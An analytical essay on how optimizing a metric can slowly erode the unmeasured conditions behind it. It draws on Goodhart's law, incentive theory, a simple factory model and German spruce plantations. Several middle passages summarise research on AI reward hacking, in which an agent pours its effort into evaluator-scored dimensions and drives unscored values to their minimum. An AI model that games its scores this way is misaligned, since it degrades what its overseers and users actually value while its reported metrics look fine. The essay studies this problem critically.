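# Delayed failures when optimizing a metric wears down the unmeasured conditions behind it

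## What the pattern is and how it differs from cheating on a measure

Organizations that manage by a number sometimes score well for years and then do badly, because the effort to raise the number has worn down something it depended on. V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article on the side effects of performance measurement includes an early factory example. According to a summary by the accounting professor James R. Martin, an emphasis on setting monthly production records led managers to neglect repairs and maintenance. For example, a manager might skip a press's week-long overhaul because stopping the press would rule out a record that month, and the press will nearly always keep running without it. The manager can then skip later overhauls and keep setting records for a good while as the inside of the machine wears out.

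People tell much the same story about timber plantations, intensive farms, schools under test-score targets and companies that stop maintaining their software. More recently they have applied it to AI, both to training a model against a score and to workplaces where an AI tool takes over the work that used to keep people skilled. The story calls for some care because it fits almost any decline that follows a success.

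### The terms

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use as a target in place of what they want. The factory's owner wants a plant that earns money for decades, and monthly output is the proxy. A *supporting condition* is something that good performance on the proxy depends on but that nobody measures or rewards, such as the state of the machines. Many supporting conditions are *stocks*, amounts that build up or run down over time. A *flow* is the amount added to or removed from a stock in each period. The remaining life of a bearing is a stock, and each month's wear is a flow out of it.

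An owner may leave the condition of the machines unmeasured because assets are hard to value. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) make this point in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, an economic model of jobs with several duties, and note that the vast majority of accounting systems write assets down on a fixed schedule from their original cost. Two presses of the same age and price therefore have the same book value, even if one crew has oiled its press every week and the other never has.

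*Erosion* is a real decline in a supporting condition, caused by the effort to raise the proxy. *Masking* is anything that keeps the proxy steady while the condition declines, such as overtime, a spare press, or a stockpile that covers for breakdowns. The *lag* is the time between the start of erosion and a visible fall in the proxy, and masking lengthens it. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, a conceptual paper on replacing staff with AI, Rohde (2026) uses "masking" for the mistake managers make when they see plausible AI output and conclude that it has replaced their people's capability. The wider sense is more useful for comparing cases, since a spare press keeps output steady even when the owner makes no such mistake.

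### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and four ways a proxy can fail

The usual reference for problems with targets is Goodhart's law. In the early 1970s central banks began to target a measure of the money supply to control inflation, and each picked the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. Goodhart (2006), in *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy*, kept the same wording. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog, he calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is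 Marilyn Strathern's restatement from 1997.

The social scientist Donald Campbell made a related claim about public statistics, and Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks his claim probably came first. Campbell's law holds that heavy use of an indicator in social decisions encourages people to corrupt the indicator and tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Damage to the process itself is close to erosion, but the law does not cover the delay that makes erosion hard to notice.

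Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they describe four variants. In the *regressional* variant, which affects every inexact measure, the proxy M is the goal G plus some error, M = G + ε, so selecting the highest values of M also selects large errors. If goal and error follow independent bell curves of equal spread, a candidate who scores 20 points above average on the proxy is expected to be only 10 points above average on the goal. The *extremal* variant arises when selection pushes the measure into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, height correlates with basketball skill, but Manheim notes that very tall people tend to be less well coordinated than moderately tall ones.

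In the *causal* variant, the manager's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, wind measurements are a good guide to where to put windmills until there are enough windmills to slow the wind. The *adversarial* variant requires other people with their own goals. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras and turn them in.

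The amount of harm depends a good deal on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds, for the simple additive model, only a very weak version of the law when the errors follow a bell curve. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, a higher M goes with a lower G among the top scorers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies this result to AI training and concludes that, under those conditions, further optimization of the proxy lowers the expected value of the goal. The proofs cover particular families of distributions, so they show that this can happen, but not how often.

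All of this describes a proxy diverging from its goal at a given moment. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) compares a statistic to an instrument that reads accurately when used for observation but falsely once someone uses it for control. In a factory that skips maintenance, however, the monthly production records can be accurate until the breakdown, and an auditor who counted the crates would confirm them every month. A reader would be misled only by using them to predict what the plant will make in five years.

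The same distinction arises in national accounting. *Report by the Commission on the Measurement of Economic Performance* (Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi, 2009) separates assessing current well-being from assessing whether it can last, which it says depends on the stocks of natural, physical, human and social capital that the present generation passes on. INSEE, the French statistics office, lists this separation among the report's main messages. Even a perfect measure of a country's income this year could reveal nothing about those stocks.

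Erosion can fairly be described as the causal variant over a longer period. If the goal is thirty years of output instead of this month's, the monthly record diverges from the goal on the day the manager skips the first overhaul, and the windmill example already has this shape. But this description makes the practical difficulty easy to miss. Most checks on a proxy compare it with the goal as it stands now, by recounting, retesting or sending an inspector, and in a case of erosion those checks find nothing wrong. Manheim comes closest to the problem in remarking that some outcomes arrive too late for any metric to capture, and that the intermediate results people can measure have a poorly understood relation to the final ones.

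### Gaming, trade-offs and erosion

People often confuse erosion with two other things. *Gaming* means raising the proxy without making the improvement it is meant to show. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating. The students knew no more than before, and a new test that same week would have shown this. In the factory, a manager would be gaming the measure by recording half-finished goods as finished.

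A visible trade-off is also different, because the people who bear the consequences have seen them and agreed to them. An owner who postpones an overhaul to finish a large order, with the repair already in next year's budget, has made a trade-off, quite possibly a good one. Most of Holmstrom and Milgrom's article is about such trade-offs. In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several duties, and the employer can observe the results of only some of them. Paying more for those results draws attention away from the other duties, so a flat wage can be the best contract even where output is easy to count.

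They then consider the case where the unobserved part is the change in a machine's value. An employer who owns the machine should offer only weak rewards for output, so that workers do not abuse it or skimp on its care. If the worker owns the returns from the machine, strong rewards are better, because the worker may otherwise use it too cautiously or spend too long looking after it. The model explains well why piece rates wear out machines. It does not explain a long run of good numbers before a bad one, because the worker in the model chooses only once and the employer, who understands the whole arrangement, accounts for the expected damage at the start.

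Erosion is a loss that nobody has accounted for, so whether a loss is erosion or a trade-off can depend on whose knowledge we consider. A plant manager may know what skipped overhauls do to a press but expect to be promoted before it fails. This is a trade-off for the manager, who is wearing out someone else's asset, but erosion for the owner, who set the target and will pay for the new press. It is more useful to classify the loss from the owner's side, because the owner is the one who could change the target.

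Real cases often mix gaming and erosion. A school that drills pupils on the format of one exam inflates its test scores, which is gaming, and if the drills displace other teaching, they may also erode what pupils can do later. Management researchers describe a "capability trap", in which people who cut upkeep to hit a target then have to cut more of it to keep hitting the target, and some of them do this knowingly. The main reason to keep the categories apart is that their remedies differ. A surprise audit catches gaming but does nothing about erosion, which someone has to find by inspecting the unmeasured conditions directly, such as the state of the machines.

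Gaming and erosion also occur together in recent theoretical work on AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Metric Illusion" in which measured economic output soars as AI agents carry out vast numbers of transactions, while unverified shortcuts build up as hidden debt and end in a sudden shock. This is partly gaming, because much of the measured activity was never worth anything to people, and partly erosion, because the underlying infrastructure weakens. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) gives a purer example of erosion. In its model, a person with an AI assistant can finish tasks faster while their own capability grows more slowly. The faster work is real, but it is a poor guide to how the person would cope if the work changed. None of this work measures erosion taking place, since these two papers derive their outcomes from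 assumptions and Rohde's paper argues from other people's studies.

### A test for particular cases

A claim that some failure fits the pattern has four parts, and each needs its own evidence.

1. People pursued a metric.
2. The metric depended on a condition that nobody tracked.
3. The pursuit itself lowered that condition.
4. The metric held steady or rose at first, and failed later.

The pursuit of a metric is usually easy to document because targets and bonus schemes leave written records. The timing is also easy to establish if the records go back far enough. Showing that the output depends on an untracked condition takes more work, though engineers, soil scientists or teachers can often demonstrate this separately, for example by restoring the condition and watching the output recover. Showing that the pursuit of the metric caused the damage is hard because there may be another cause,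 such as a bad batch of steel in a machine that failed or a drought that would have killed any forest.

Goodhart's own evidence had this weakness. The years 1973 and 1974 brought an oil shock, a sharp rise in inflation and a property boom and bust, any of which might have upset the old monetary relationships. He answered that the breakdown seemed most extreme in the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. This is the right kind of argument, since targeted and untargeted measures went through the same shocks, but it isn't conclusive. Each bank had chosen its aggregate for its unusually steady record, and because of the regressional effect, a measure picked for past steadiness tends to look less steady afterward even if nobody tries to control it.

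Hindsight adds a separate problem because people look for causes after a failure but seldom after a success. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 factories put off maintenance, and that one factory in ten fails within a decade whether or not it does so. Of the 100 factories that fail, 60 will have put off maintenance. A historian who studies only the failures will find neglect in most of them, and it will seem a persuasive explanation. The historian will miss the 540 factories that also put off maintenance and are still running. Such survivors matter because many targets do no lasting harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats proxy optimization as one route to disaster, but acknowledges that not every proxy becomes harmful and that the effects depend on the measure, the available choices and the setting. Picking cases in hindsight can also hide erosion, since a case still looks like a success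 if its delayed failure has not happened yet.

Comparing plants that failed with those that survived helps test whether pushing output caused the failures. If plants that pushed output harder wore out sooner than similar plants in the same market, the shared market cannot explain the difference, though the plants may still differ in some other way. Random assignment would address that problem, but nobody randomly assigns forests or school systems to different policies for forty years. Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* argues for quasi-experiments, which carefully compare groups that were not randomly assigned, when the alternative is no evaluation at all. A written warning from before the failure also helps if it identifies the condition that is running down. It shows that the explanation was not invented afterward, although a forecaster can still be right about the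 collapse and wrong about its cause.

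## How output can stay on target while its source runs down

A metric often doesn't fall as soon as the condition behind it starts to decline, because a stock takes time to run down and because people can make up for a shrinking stock by drawing on it harder. A two-equation model shows both effects.

### A model with one stock

Take a factory whose staff divide a fixed amount of effort between running the machines and looking after them. Let x be the share that goes into production, which leaves 1 − x for upkeep. Let S be the condition of the machines, on a scale where their condition at the start is 1. Output in any year is

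y = xS

and the condition carries over from one year to the next:

S(next year) = 0.9S + 0.25(1 − x)

The machines lose a tenth of their condition each year, and upkeep restores some of it. At x = 0.6, wear removes 0.10 and upkeep restores 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, so output stays at 0.60 indefinitely. The numbers are invented, so only the structure matters. Production effort raises output immediately, while upkeep raises it later by improving the machines' condition, S.

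If the manager keeps x fixed, the machines eventually settle at a condition of 2.5(1 − x), which makes long-run output 2.5x(1 − x). Long-run output peaks at 0.625 when x = 0.5, so the factory starts out with slightly too little upkeep. Its manager could hardly learn this by experiment, because cutting x to 0.5 would immediately lower output to 0.50. Output would not get back above 0.60 until year 16, and the eventual gain would be 4 percent. Raising x, by contrast, increases output immediately. In *Capability Erosion Dynamics*, Rahmandad and Repenning (2016) call this kind of problem the "adaptation trap", in which managers who search for the best workload by local adjustments end up overloading their organization, despite good intentions.

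### One push for more output

Suppose the manager raises x from 0.6 to 0.8 in year 0 and leaves it there. Output jumps to 0.80 because the machines are still in good condition from years of proper upkeep. It then falls a little each year, but in year 3 it is still 15 percent above the old level, and the manager has no obvious reason to regret the change. Output first drops below the old level of 0.60 in year 7, when it reaches 0.59, and in the long run it approaches 0.40. By the end of year 6 the extra output totals 0.69, somewhat more than a normal year's production. Later losses cancel that gain by about year 17.

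The owner may still prefer this plan. An owner who discounts future output at 10 percent a year would be indifferent between the push and the old routine, and a less patient one would choose the push even knowing the consequences. A long decline after a good start therefore does not prove that the owner made a mistake. The decline is a trade-off if the owner foresaw it and erosion otherwise.

How long output stays high depends on how fast the stock decays. If the machines lost only 2 percent of their condition each year, and upkeep were scaled down so that x = 0.6 still held them steady, output after the same push would stay above 0.60 until year 35. The manager responsible would probably have retired by then. If the machines lost half their condition each year, output would be below the old level in year 2, and the manager would have a fair chance of working out why.

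Correcting the problem lowers output at first. If the manager returns x to 0.6 in year 7, when the machines are at 0.74, output falls at once from 0.59 to 0.44 and then recovers slowly. For more than five years, it stays below what the factory would have made without the correction. In year 10, for example, the factory makes 0.49 if it has resumed proper upkeep and 0.54 if it is still neglecting it. The corrected factory's total output since year 7 does not catch up until about year 19, so anyone who judged the correction by a few years of results would conclude that it had failed.

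### Holding output at a fixed target

In that first run, output declines gradually, so an attentive owner could notice. A fixed target removes even this signal. Suppose the owner asks for 0.70 every year and the manager raises x just enough each time to deliver it.

| Year | Share to production (x) | Share to upkeep | Condition (S) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 74% | 26% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
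| 4 | 79% | 21% | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 86% | 14% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 99% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The factory meets its target exactly from year 0 to year 8. In year 9 it puts all its effort into production but makes only 0.64, and with no upkeep, output then falls by a tenth every year. The target was never sustainable, because no fixed division of effort can sustain output above 0.625. The factory could meet it for nine years only because its machines were in good condition in year 0.

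The only warning is the rise in x, the share of effort going to production. The manager needs an extra 1.8 percentage points of effort for production in year 1 and an extra 7.3 points in year 8. This extra effort masks the previous year's wear, but it also speeds up the decline because it is taken from the current year's upkeep.

The standard productivity figure, output per hour worked, would not show the problem either. Total effort is constant, so the figure stays at 0.70 throughout. Output per hour of *production* work falls from 1.00 to 0.71. In this model that ratio equals S, the condition of the machines, so a manager with accurate records of how staff divided their time could calculate S without inspecting the machines.

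*Insights from Modeling the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Morrison, 2007) simulates a more detailed version of the same arrangement. The model's structure comes from the causal diagram in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002), which was based on a study of one firm. Workers divide 4,000 hours a week between making the product and fixing flaws in the production process, and these flaws determine what fraction of the product is defective. Usable output is production time multiplied by the fraction of the product that isn't defective, which has the same form as xS.

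In one run, the manager raises the target moderately in week 10. Output reaches the new level by about week 24, and the change looks complete to the manager. But flaws keep accumulating long afterward, and the workers keep shifting hours from repair to production to compensate. The run ends with output steady at the new target, though with more flaws than before. After a larger increase in the target, output rises at first and then falls, until the workers spend every hour on production and nine-tenths of what they make is defective.

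Morrison gives the simulated workers complete and immediate knowledge of the state of the system, which real workers never have, to rule out misperception as the cause of the decline. The decline comes from a rule that always puts production first and leaves repair whatever time remains. Morrison's results, like those for the factory above, come from simulations, so they show that the rule is enough to produce the pattern, but not how many real organizations follow it.

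### Why output alone cannot identify the stock

Output is the product of two quantities, S and x, so many different pairs of values give the same output. A well-kept factory with S = 1.5 and x = 0.4 and a more worn one with S = 1.0 and x = 0.6 can both make 0.60 a year forever. Morrison likewise finds that almost every achievable level of steady output in the simulation corresponds to two different divisions of time, one with much more slack than the other.

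Now suppose the owner of both factories raises the target to 0.62. The well-kept factory can meet it indefinitely, and its machines settle at a condition of about 1.36. The worn factory's machines start below a threshold under which each decline in condition causes further decline. That factory also meets the target at first, but misses it in year 25. Until then the two output records are identical, so an analyst who had both records and knew both equations exactly could not tell which factory was in trouble.

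Output does set a lower limit on the machines' condition. Since x cannot exceed 1, a factory that makes 0.70 must have machines in a condition of at least 0.70. But this limit becomes informative only when the factory has almost no upkeep left to cut, which happens in year 8 of the second run.

To find the stock any earlier, the owner needs a second measurement. The owner can record x, inspect the machines directly, or run the factory flat out for a day, since output equals S when x = 1. The last option is a stress test, and it does little harm here because it skips only one day of upkeep. Recording x accurately is hard because staff may log a hurried inspection as a full one, or keep up production by working unrecorded evenings. Either would make the ratio of output to recorded production hours too high.

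### Paying for one task out of several

The manager's choices are given in the model, which describes only their consequences. Economists have studied why anyone would make those choices, and the central result is in Holmstrom and Milgrom. Their clearest example is home renovation contracts, which rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though homeowners care a lot about delays and such a bonus would be easy to add.

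In the formal version, the contractor divides attention between a part of the job that the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time, and a part that the homeowner can't, such as care over details. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate multiplied by measured performance. The proof needs three further assumptions:

- The personal cost of the work depends only on the total attention the contractor gives, so an hour on one part costs the same as an hour on the other.
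- The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without any bonus.
- The unmeasured part is essential, in that a job with no care at all is worth nothing to the homeowner.

Under these assumptions the best bonus rate is zero, even for a contractor who does not mind financial risk. Without a bonus, the contractor doesn't care how the hours are divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus makes an hour on the measured part worth more to the contractor than an hour on the rest, so the contractor spends all the hours there and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for measured performance is no better, because the contractor then neglects timeliness and works less overall.

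The first assumption makes that result more clear-cut than anything likely to hold in practice. In a more general version, Holmstrom and Milgrom let work on one task make the other harder or easier. If work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one harder, the best bonus shrinks and can even become negative. If the two tasks help each other, as when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach advanced ones, the best bonus grows. Strong incentives on a metric are therefore dangerous mainly when raising it competes with unmeasured work.

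For the same reason, they advise rewarding output weakly when the employer owns the machine and strongly when the worker does. In their model, profit is B + V, where B is this period's net receipts and V is the unmeasured change in the machine's value. If both production and upkeep are worth having, an employee's best bonus rate is again zero. The fast-food industry fits this well. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales, so they kept at least 90 percent, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. This evidence supports the theory but doesn't test it, because franchisees and hired managers may differ in other ways.

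We can calculate V for the factory. One year at x = 0.8 adds 0.20 to output and lowers the machines' condition by 0.05. If x then returns to 0.6, the damage reduces output by 0.03 the next year, 0.027 the year after and so on, for a total of 0.30. The accounts show a gain of 0.20, but the net result, without discounting, is a loss of 0.10. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the later losses equal the gain.

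In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, damage of this kind never affects measured output. V is added to B, so a neglected machine is worth less but produces as much as ever. They describe the model as best suited to pay over "a month, a quarter, or perhaps a year", and they use their earlier result to show that a single choice of effort gives the same answer as continuous choices over the period. In the continuous version, too, performance at each moment depends on effort at that moment. The model therefore can't predict a lag or its length.

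*Dynamic multitasking and managerial investment incentives* (Hoffmann and Pfeil, 2021), a later paper, does include time. In its model, a manager's investment in future profitability lowers current performance, and the owner can't write that investment into a contract. Under the best contract, the manager invests too little in firms where the returns to investment are low and too much where they are high. Paying managers partly on current results therefore doesn't always make them neglect the future, at least when the owner designs the contract with the future in mind.

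One remedy in the 1991 article applies directly to the factory. If caring for a machine can be separated from using it, the owner can give the two tasks to different people and reward output strongly without harming upkeep. In the model, the production manager would not be allowed to borrow the maintenance crew, so x would stay constant. The manager would then miss a target of 0.70 early, while the machines were still sound.

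Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, extend the multitask result to AI systems. They assume that an AI agent divides limited resources among several dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluators score. The agent's behavior on scored dimensions reflects both the score and what the designer wants, while on unscored dimensions it reflects only what the designer wants. Suppose two dimensions matter equally but evaluators score only one, the score and the designer's wishes have equal influence, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The agent then spends 80 percent of its effort on the scored dimension, although an even split would be best. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the distortion is weaker when effort on scored dimensions also benefits the unscored ones. Their analysis covers a single period, and they leave a model with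 several periods to future work.

### Optimizing part of what people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how much harm an incomplete objective can do if an AI system pursues it without limit. In their model, the world has several attributes that people value, and more of each is always better. They all draw on shared resources, so beyond some point raising one requires lowering another. The system's objective covers only some of the attributes, and the system keeps improving that objective until it is as high as the shared resources allow.

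Their illustration is a content recommender. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because these are easier to measure. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, which starts from a ranking with high diversity and well-being, total value rises, levels off and then falls, while the system's own score keeps improving.

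The first theorem is that if the process settles down, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its minimum. If any such attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in the objective, so the process would not yet have settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome need not be bad in itself, since the minimum may be tolerable.

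Under the second theorem, full optimization of any incomplete objective will push total value to any chosen level or below, however low, if two conditions hold. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. (Formally, the set of feasible states at or above any given level of value must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Second, at least one attribute outside the objective must be able to fall far enough. The first condition is both necessary and sufficient for the general guarantee. Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy it if value and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and the resources needed to increase an attribute by one more unit never fall close to zero.

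The second condition matters a good deal in practice. In the recommender example with a floor at zero, the loss stops at 14.1 out of 20, which is serious but limited. The theorem applies where something people care about can fall a long way and the optimizer can trade it away without restriction, so it gives no reason to expect disaster from every incomplete objective.

The curve of total value in this example looks like the factory's output after the push to x = 0.8, but in the recommender, value declines while the metric continues to rise. Ad revenue does not depend on community well-being, so the system can drive well-being to its minimum without reducing revenue. Someone who watched only the metric would see neither a warning nor a failure. Time in this model measures only how far the optimization has gone and has no fixed relation to years. Like the multitask result, the theorem is about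 neglect and has no implications for lags.

The metric itself fails after a lag only if the neglected condition feeds back into it slowly, which both results leave out. Because of this feedback, a system that knew both equations and maximized the factory's output over the very long run would choose x = 0.5 and maintain the machines, even though nobody had told it to value them. The same system would still drain anything its metric did not depend on. Erosion of a supporting condition therefore requires an optimizer that is short-sighted, impatient or unaware of the connection, while the harm in the theorem requires none of these.

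Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the system to hold constant every attribute its objective leaves out. Improving the objective can then only do good, though they admit that this is hard to arrange when the attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement until too many attributes matter equally, as long as the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the interval between revisions. But the people in the model see the complete state of the world at each revision. An owner who received only the factory's output figures would see 0.70 at every review for nine years and would have no reason to revise the objective.

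## Removing what the metric does not count: planted conifer forests in Germany

Between about 1765 and 1800, officials in Prussia and Saxony worked out how to manage forests by calculation, and over the next century German foresters replaced much of the country's mixed woodland with planted conifers. *Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998), a study of failed government schemes, treats this as a parable. In his account, the spruce grew very well for one generation and then faltered because foresters had cleared away everything that did not count as timber. The damage to the soil is well documented, but there is much less evidence that it slowed growth across Germany, and growth has sped up on the oldest experimental plots in Central Europe.

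### Turning a forest into a timber account

Earlier foresters had divided a forest into as many equal plots as there were years in the growth cycle, and cut one plot a year. Revenue was unreliable because maps were poor and the large, valuable trees grew unevenly across the plots. By the late eighteenth century wood was also running short, and officials feared a loss of income and mass poaching of firewood.

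Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at a more precise count. His assistants walked side by side through a surveyed sample plot carrying nails in five colors, one for each size of tree, and hammered the matching nail into every tree they passed. They subtracted the leftover nails from the starting number to get the count in each size class. Mathematicians then used the formula for the volume of a cone to calculate the saleable wood in a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of each size, and checked the results against real trees. Foresters compiled the figures into yield tables by size and age. With these and a few field tests, a forester could estimate how much timber a whole forest held and how fast it was growing.

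The foresters' stated goal, to "deliver the greatest possible constant volume of wood", was a long-term one. They kept careful track of one stock, the standing timber, and tried not to cut it faster than it grew back. But their tables were based on the assumption that growing conditions would stay the same, so a forester who relied on them would have had no reason to notice a change in the soil.

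Foresters then began to make real forests resemble the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large areas at once in straight rows. Relatively unskilled crews could tend such a forest by following a few rules, and merchants got logs of uniform size. Norway spruce was the favorite because it was hardy, grew fast and sold well. About three-quarters of the species in the old forests had been broadleaf, according to Scott, while conifers dominated the new ones.

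Foresters had reasons to plant conifers besides the timber account. Axer, Kluckow and Wagner (2022), in *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century*, describe land that overcutting, grazing and litter removal had already stripped, just as industrial demand for wood was rising. Conifers were easy to plant on open ground, while young beech suffered from frost and browsing deer. Many of the spruce plantations were therefore planted to repair damaged land, and comparing them with an untouched old forest makes them look worse than they were.

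### What the foresters removed

Mixed litter affects soil chemistry. Spruce needles rot more slowly than the leaves of most broadleaf trees, so under pure spruce they tend to build up in a thick, acid layer that holds on to nutrients. Axer and colleagues cite numerous studies that found more acid topsoil, a build-up of humus and a loss of available nutrients under spruce and pine. Norway spruce roots also reach about a metre less deep than beech roots on average, so a pure spruce stand uses less of the deep water and nutrients and is less firmly anchored against the wind.

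A remedy from the 1920s tests the litter explanation. Foresters in the Ore Mountains of Saxony planted small circles of beech inside spruce stands, 40 to 50 metres apart, hoping that the beech leaves would improve the soil between them. Almost a century later, Axer and colleagues measured the humus along lines through four of these circles. The humus was thinnest and most biologically active among the beeches, and the benefit extended about 40 metres from the centre. This is decent evidence that the missing leaves mattered to the soil, but the study did not measure how fast the spruce grew. Spruce can take up enough nutrients across a wide range of soil chemistry, so poorer humus does not always mean slower growth.

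Deadwood and undergrowth return organic matter to the soil and house animals that eat pests. When foresters hauled away dead trees, woodpeckers and owls lost their nesting holes. German foresters later put up nest boxes, reintroduced spiders and raised ant colonies, which local schoolchildren tended. Scott points out that they kept the single-species planting that had made these measures necessary.

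A mix of ages and species limits the damage from any one event. A gale that fells tall old trees usually spares short young ones, and a beetle that feeds on spruce leaves beech alone. In an even-aged stand of spruce, all the trees become tall enough to be vulnerable to gales at the same time, and the beetle can infest any of them.

Soil depletion slows growth gradually, like the worn machines in the factory model. Exposure to storms and beetles, by contrast, may do no harm for sixty years and then destroy the stand in one season, with no earlier slowdown in growth. Scott's argument combines these two kinds of damage, but they need different evidence.

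Either kind of damage can take a very long time to appear. Suppose a forester planted spruce in 1820 and a successor felled it in 1900. The replacement trees would need twenty or thirty years before their height showed whether they were growing as well as the first crop. Someone in the 1920s would then have to find the nineteenth-century measurements and establish that they came from the same ground. FAO's *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review by the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, notes that foresters rarely keep records from one rotation (the period from planting to felling) to the next. Measurement methods also change, and the exact location of old plots is often unclear.

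### Where the figure of 20 to 30 percent comes from

Scott's evidence for the decline is a passage from Plochmann's *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (Oregon State University, 1968). Plochmann reports that many pure stands grew excellently in the first generation but fell back in the second, and that the effects took about a century to show clearly. He writes that a drop of "one or two site classes" over two or three generations of pure spruce is well known and frequently observed, and that it amounts to a production loss of 20 to 30 percent. A site class is a grade of how productive land is, usually judged by the height trees reach at a given age. Plochmann's claim is therefore about how much wood the land can grow, although Scott describes site class as a grade of timber quality.

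In Scott's explanation of the decline, the first spruce crop resembles the factory in its first few years of high output. The spruce apparently grew so well because it used fertility that the old forest had built up over centuries, and growth fell once that was gone. This is plausible, but the passage he quotes gives no plots, regions or number of stands, and Plochmann warns that he can offer only a simplified explanation. The explanation also fits awkwardly with Scott's remark that people had severely degraded many of the old forests before the planting began, because poorer soil in 1800 would have left the first spruce crop less stored fertility to use up.

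The word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, also causes confusion. Scott says it entered German to describe the worst cases of this decline, but it became famous in the early 1980s for the fear that air pollution was about to kill forests across Central Europe. That collapse didn't happen. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014) recall in *Changes of forest stand dynamics in Europe* that scientists were reporting faster growth while the public was debating imminent collapse, and that people at first took these reports for exceptions. Acid rain did harm forests in some places, perhaps mainly on mountaintops. None of this shows whether a second crop of spruce grows worse than the first, so Waldsterben should not count as evidence for or against Scott's argument.

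### Whether spruce growth actually fell

The classic study of the decline is Wiedemann (1925), *Zuwachsrückgang und Wuchsstockungen der Fichte*, which foresters usually cite as Wiedemann (1923). The Saxon finance ministry commissioned it to examine falling and stagnating spruce growth at middle and low elevations in the state forests. Significant areas of second- and third-generation spruce were growing poorly and looked unhealthy, so Plochmann's account of the decline has some basis in observation.

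The cause is harder to establish. Axer and colleagues cite the study as showing that degraded soil slowed the growth of spruce after repeated rotations, which supports Scott's account. Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, lists insects, air pollution, monoculture and intensive management among the proposed explanations, and concludes that much of the trouble came from planting spruce on sites that did not suit it. On that view, the foresters chose unsuitable land rather than wearing out good land, although a preference for the most profitable tree could well have led them to that mistake.

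Earlier litter removal may also have damaged the soil. Farmers raked up leaves and needles as bedding for their animals, which took nutrients out of the forest. Ericsson (1994), writing about forest nutrient cycles, notes that site quality declined where people combined timber production with litter removal for cowsheds and stables. This bears on the part of the four-part test about whether pursuing the metric caused the damage. If litter removal alone impoverished the soil, the pursuit of timber did not, and foresters who tried to keep villagers out of the woods were protecting it. But both explanations could be true, because soil that had lost a century of litter would have been a bad place to plant spruce, and acid needles could have made it worse.

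Later work suggests that the problem was less widespread than Plochmann implies. According to FAO's review, investigations after the 1920s did not confirm an extensive decline in Germany. The review also notes that most comparisons between rotations began because someone was already worried about yields, so the older literature may overrepresent the problem areas.

The best long records come from experimental plots that foresters have measured since the 1870s. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014), in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, analyzed 36 plots of spruce and 22 of beech, all pure and even-aged. A 75-year-old spruce stand in 2000 was adding about 10 percent more wood a year than one of the same age in 1960, and a beech stand about 30 percent more. Some plots have records of successive stands at the same location, so first crops on fresh land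 don't fully explain the rise.

This is strong evidence against a general 20 to 30 percent decline in the growth of pure spruce. It is weaker evidence that the soil was unharmed, because other conditions that affect growth also changed. Germany warmed by about 1°C during the twentieth century, the growing season lengthened, and carbon dioxide in the air rose. The nitrogen reaching the ground from the air increased from about 2.5 kilograms per hectare a year in 1900 to more than 9 a century later. Pretzsch and colleagues think warming and longer growing seasons caused most of the faster growth, particularly on fertile sites. FAO's review of faster growth across Europe also lists better planting stock and the end of litter raking as possible causes, although tree breeding is an unlikely explanation on the experimental plots.

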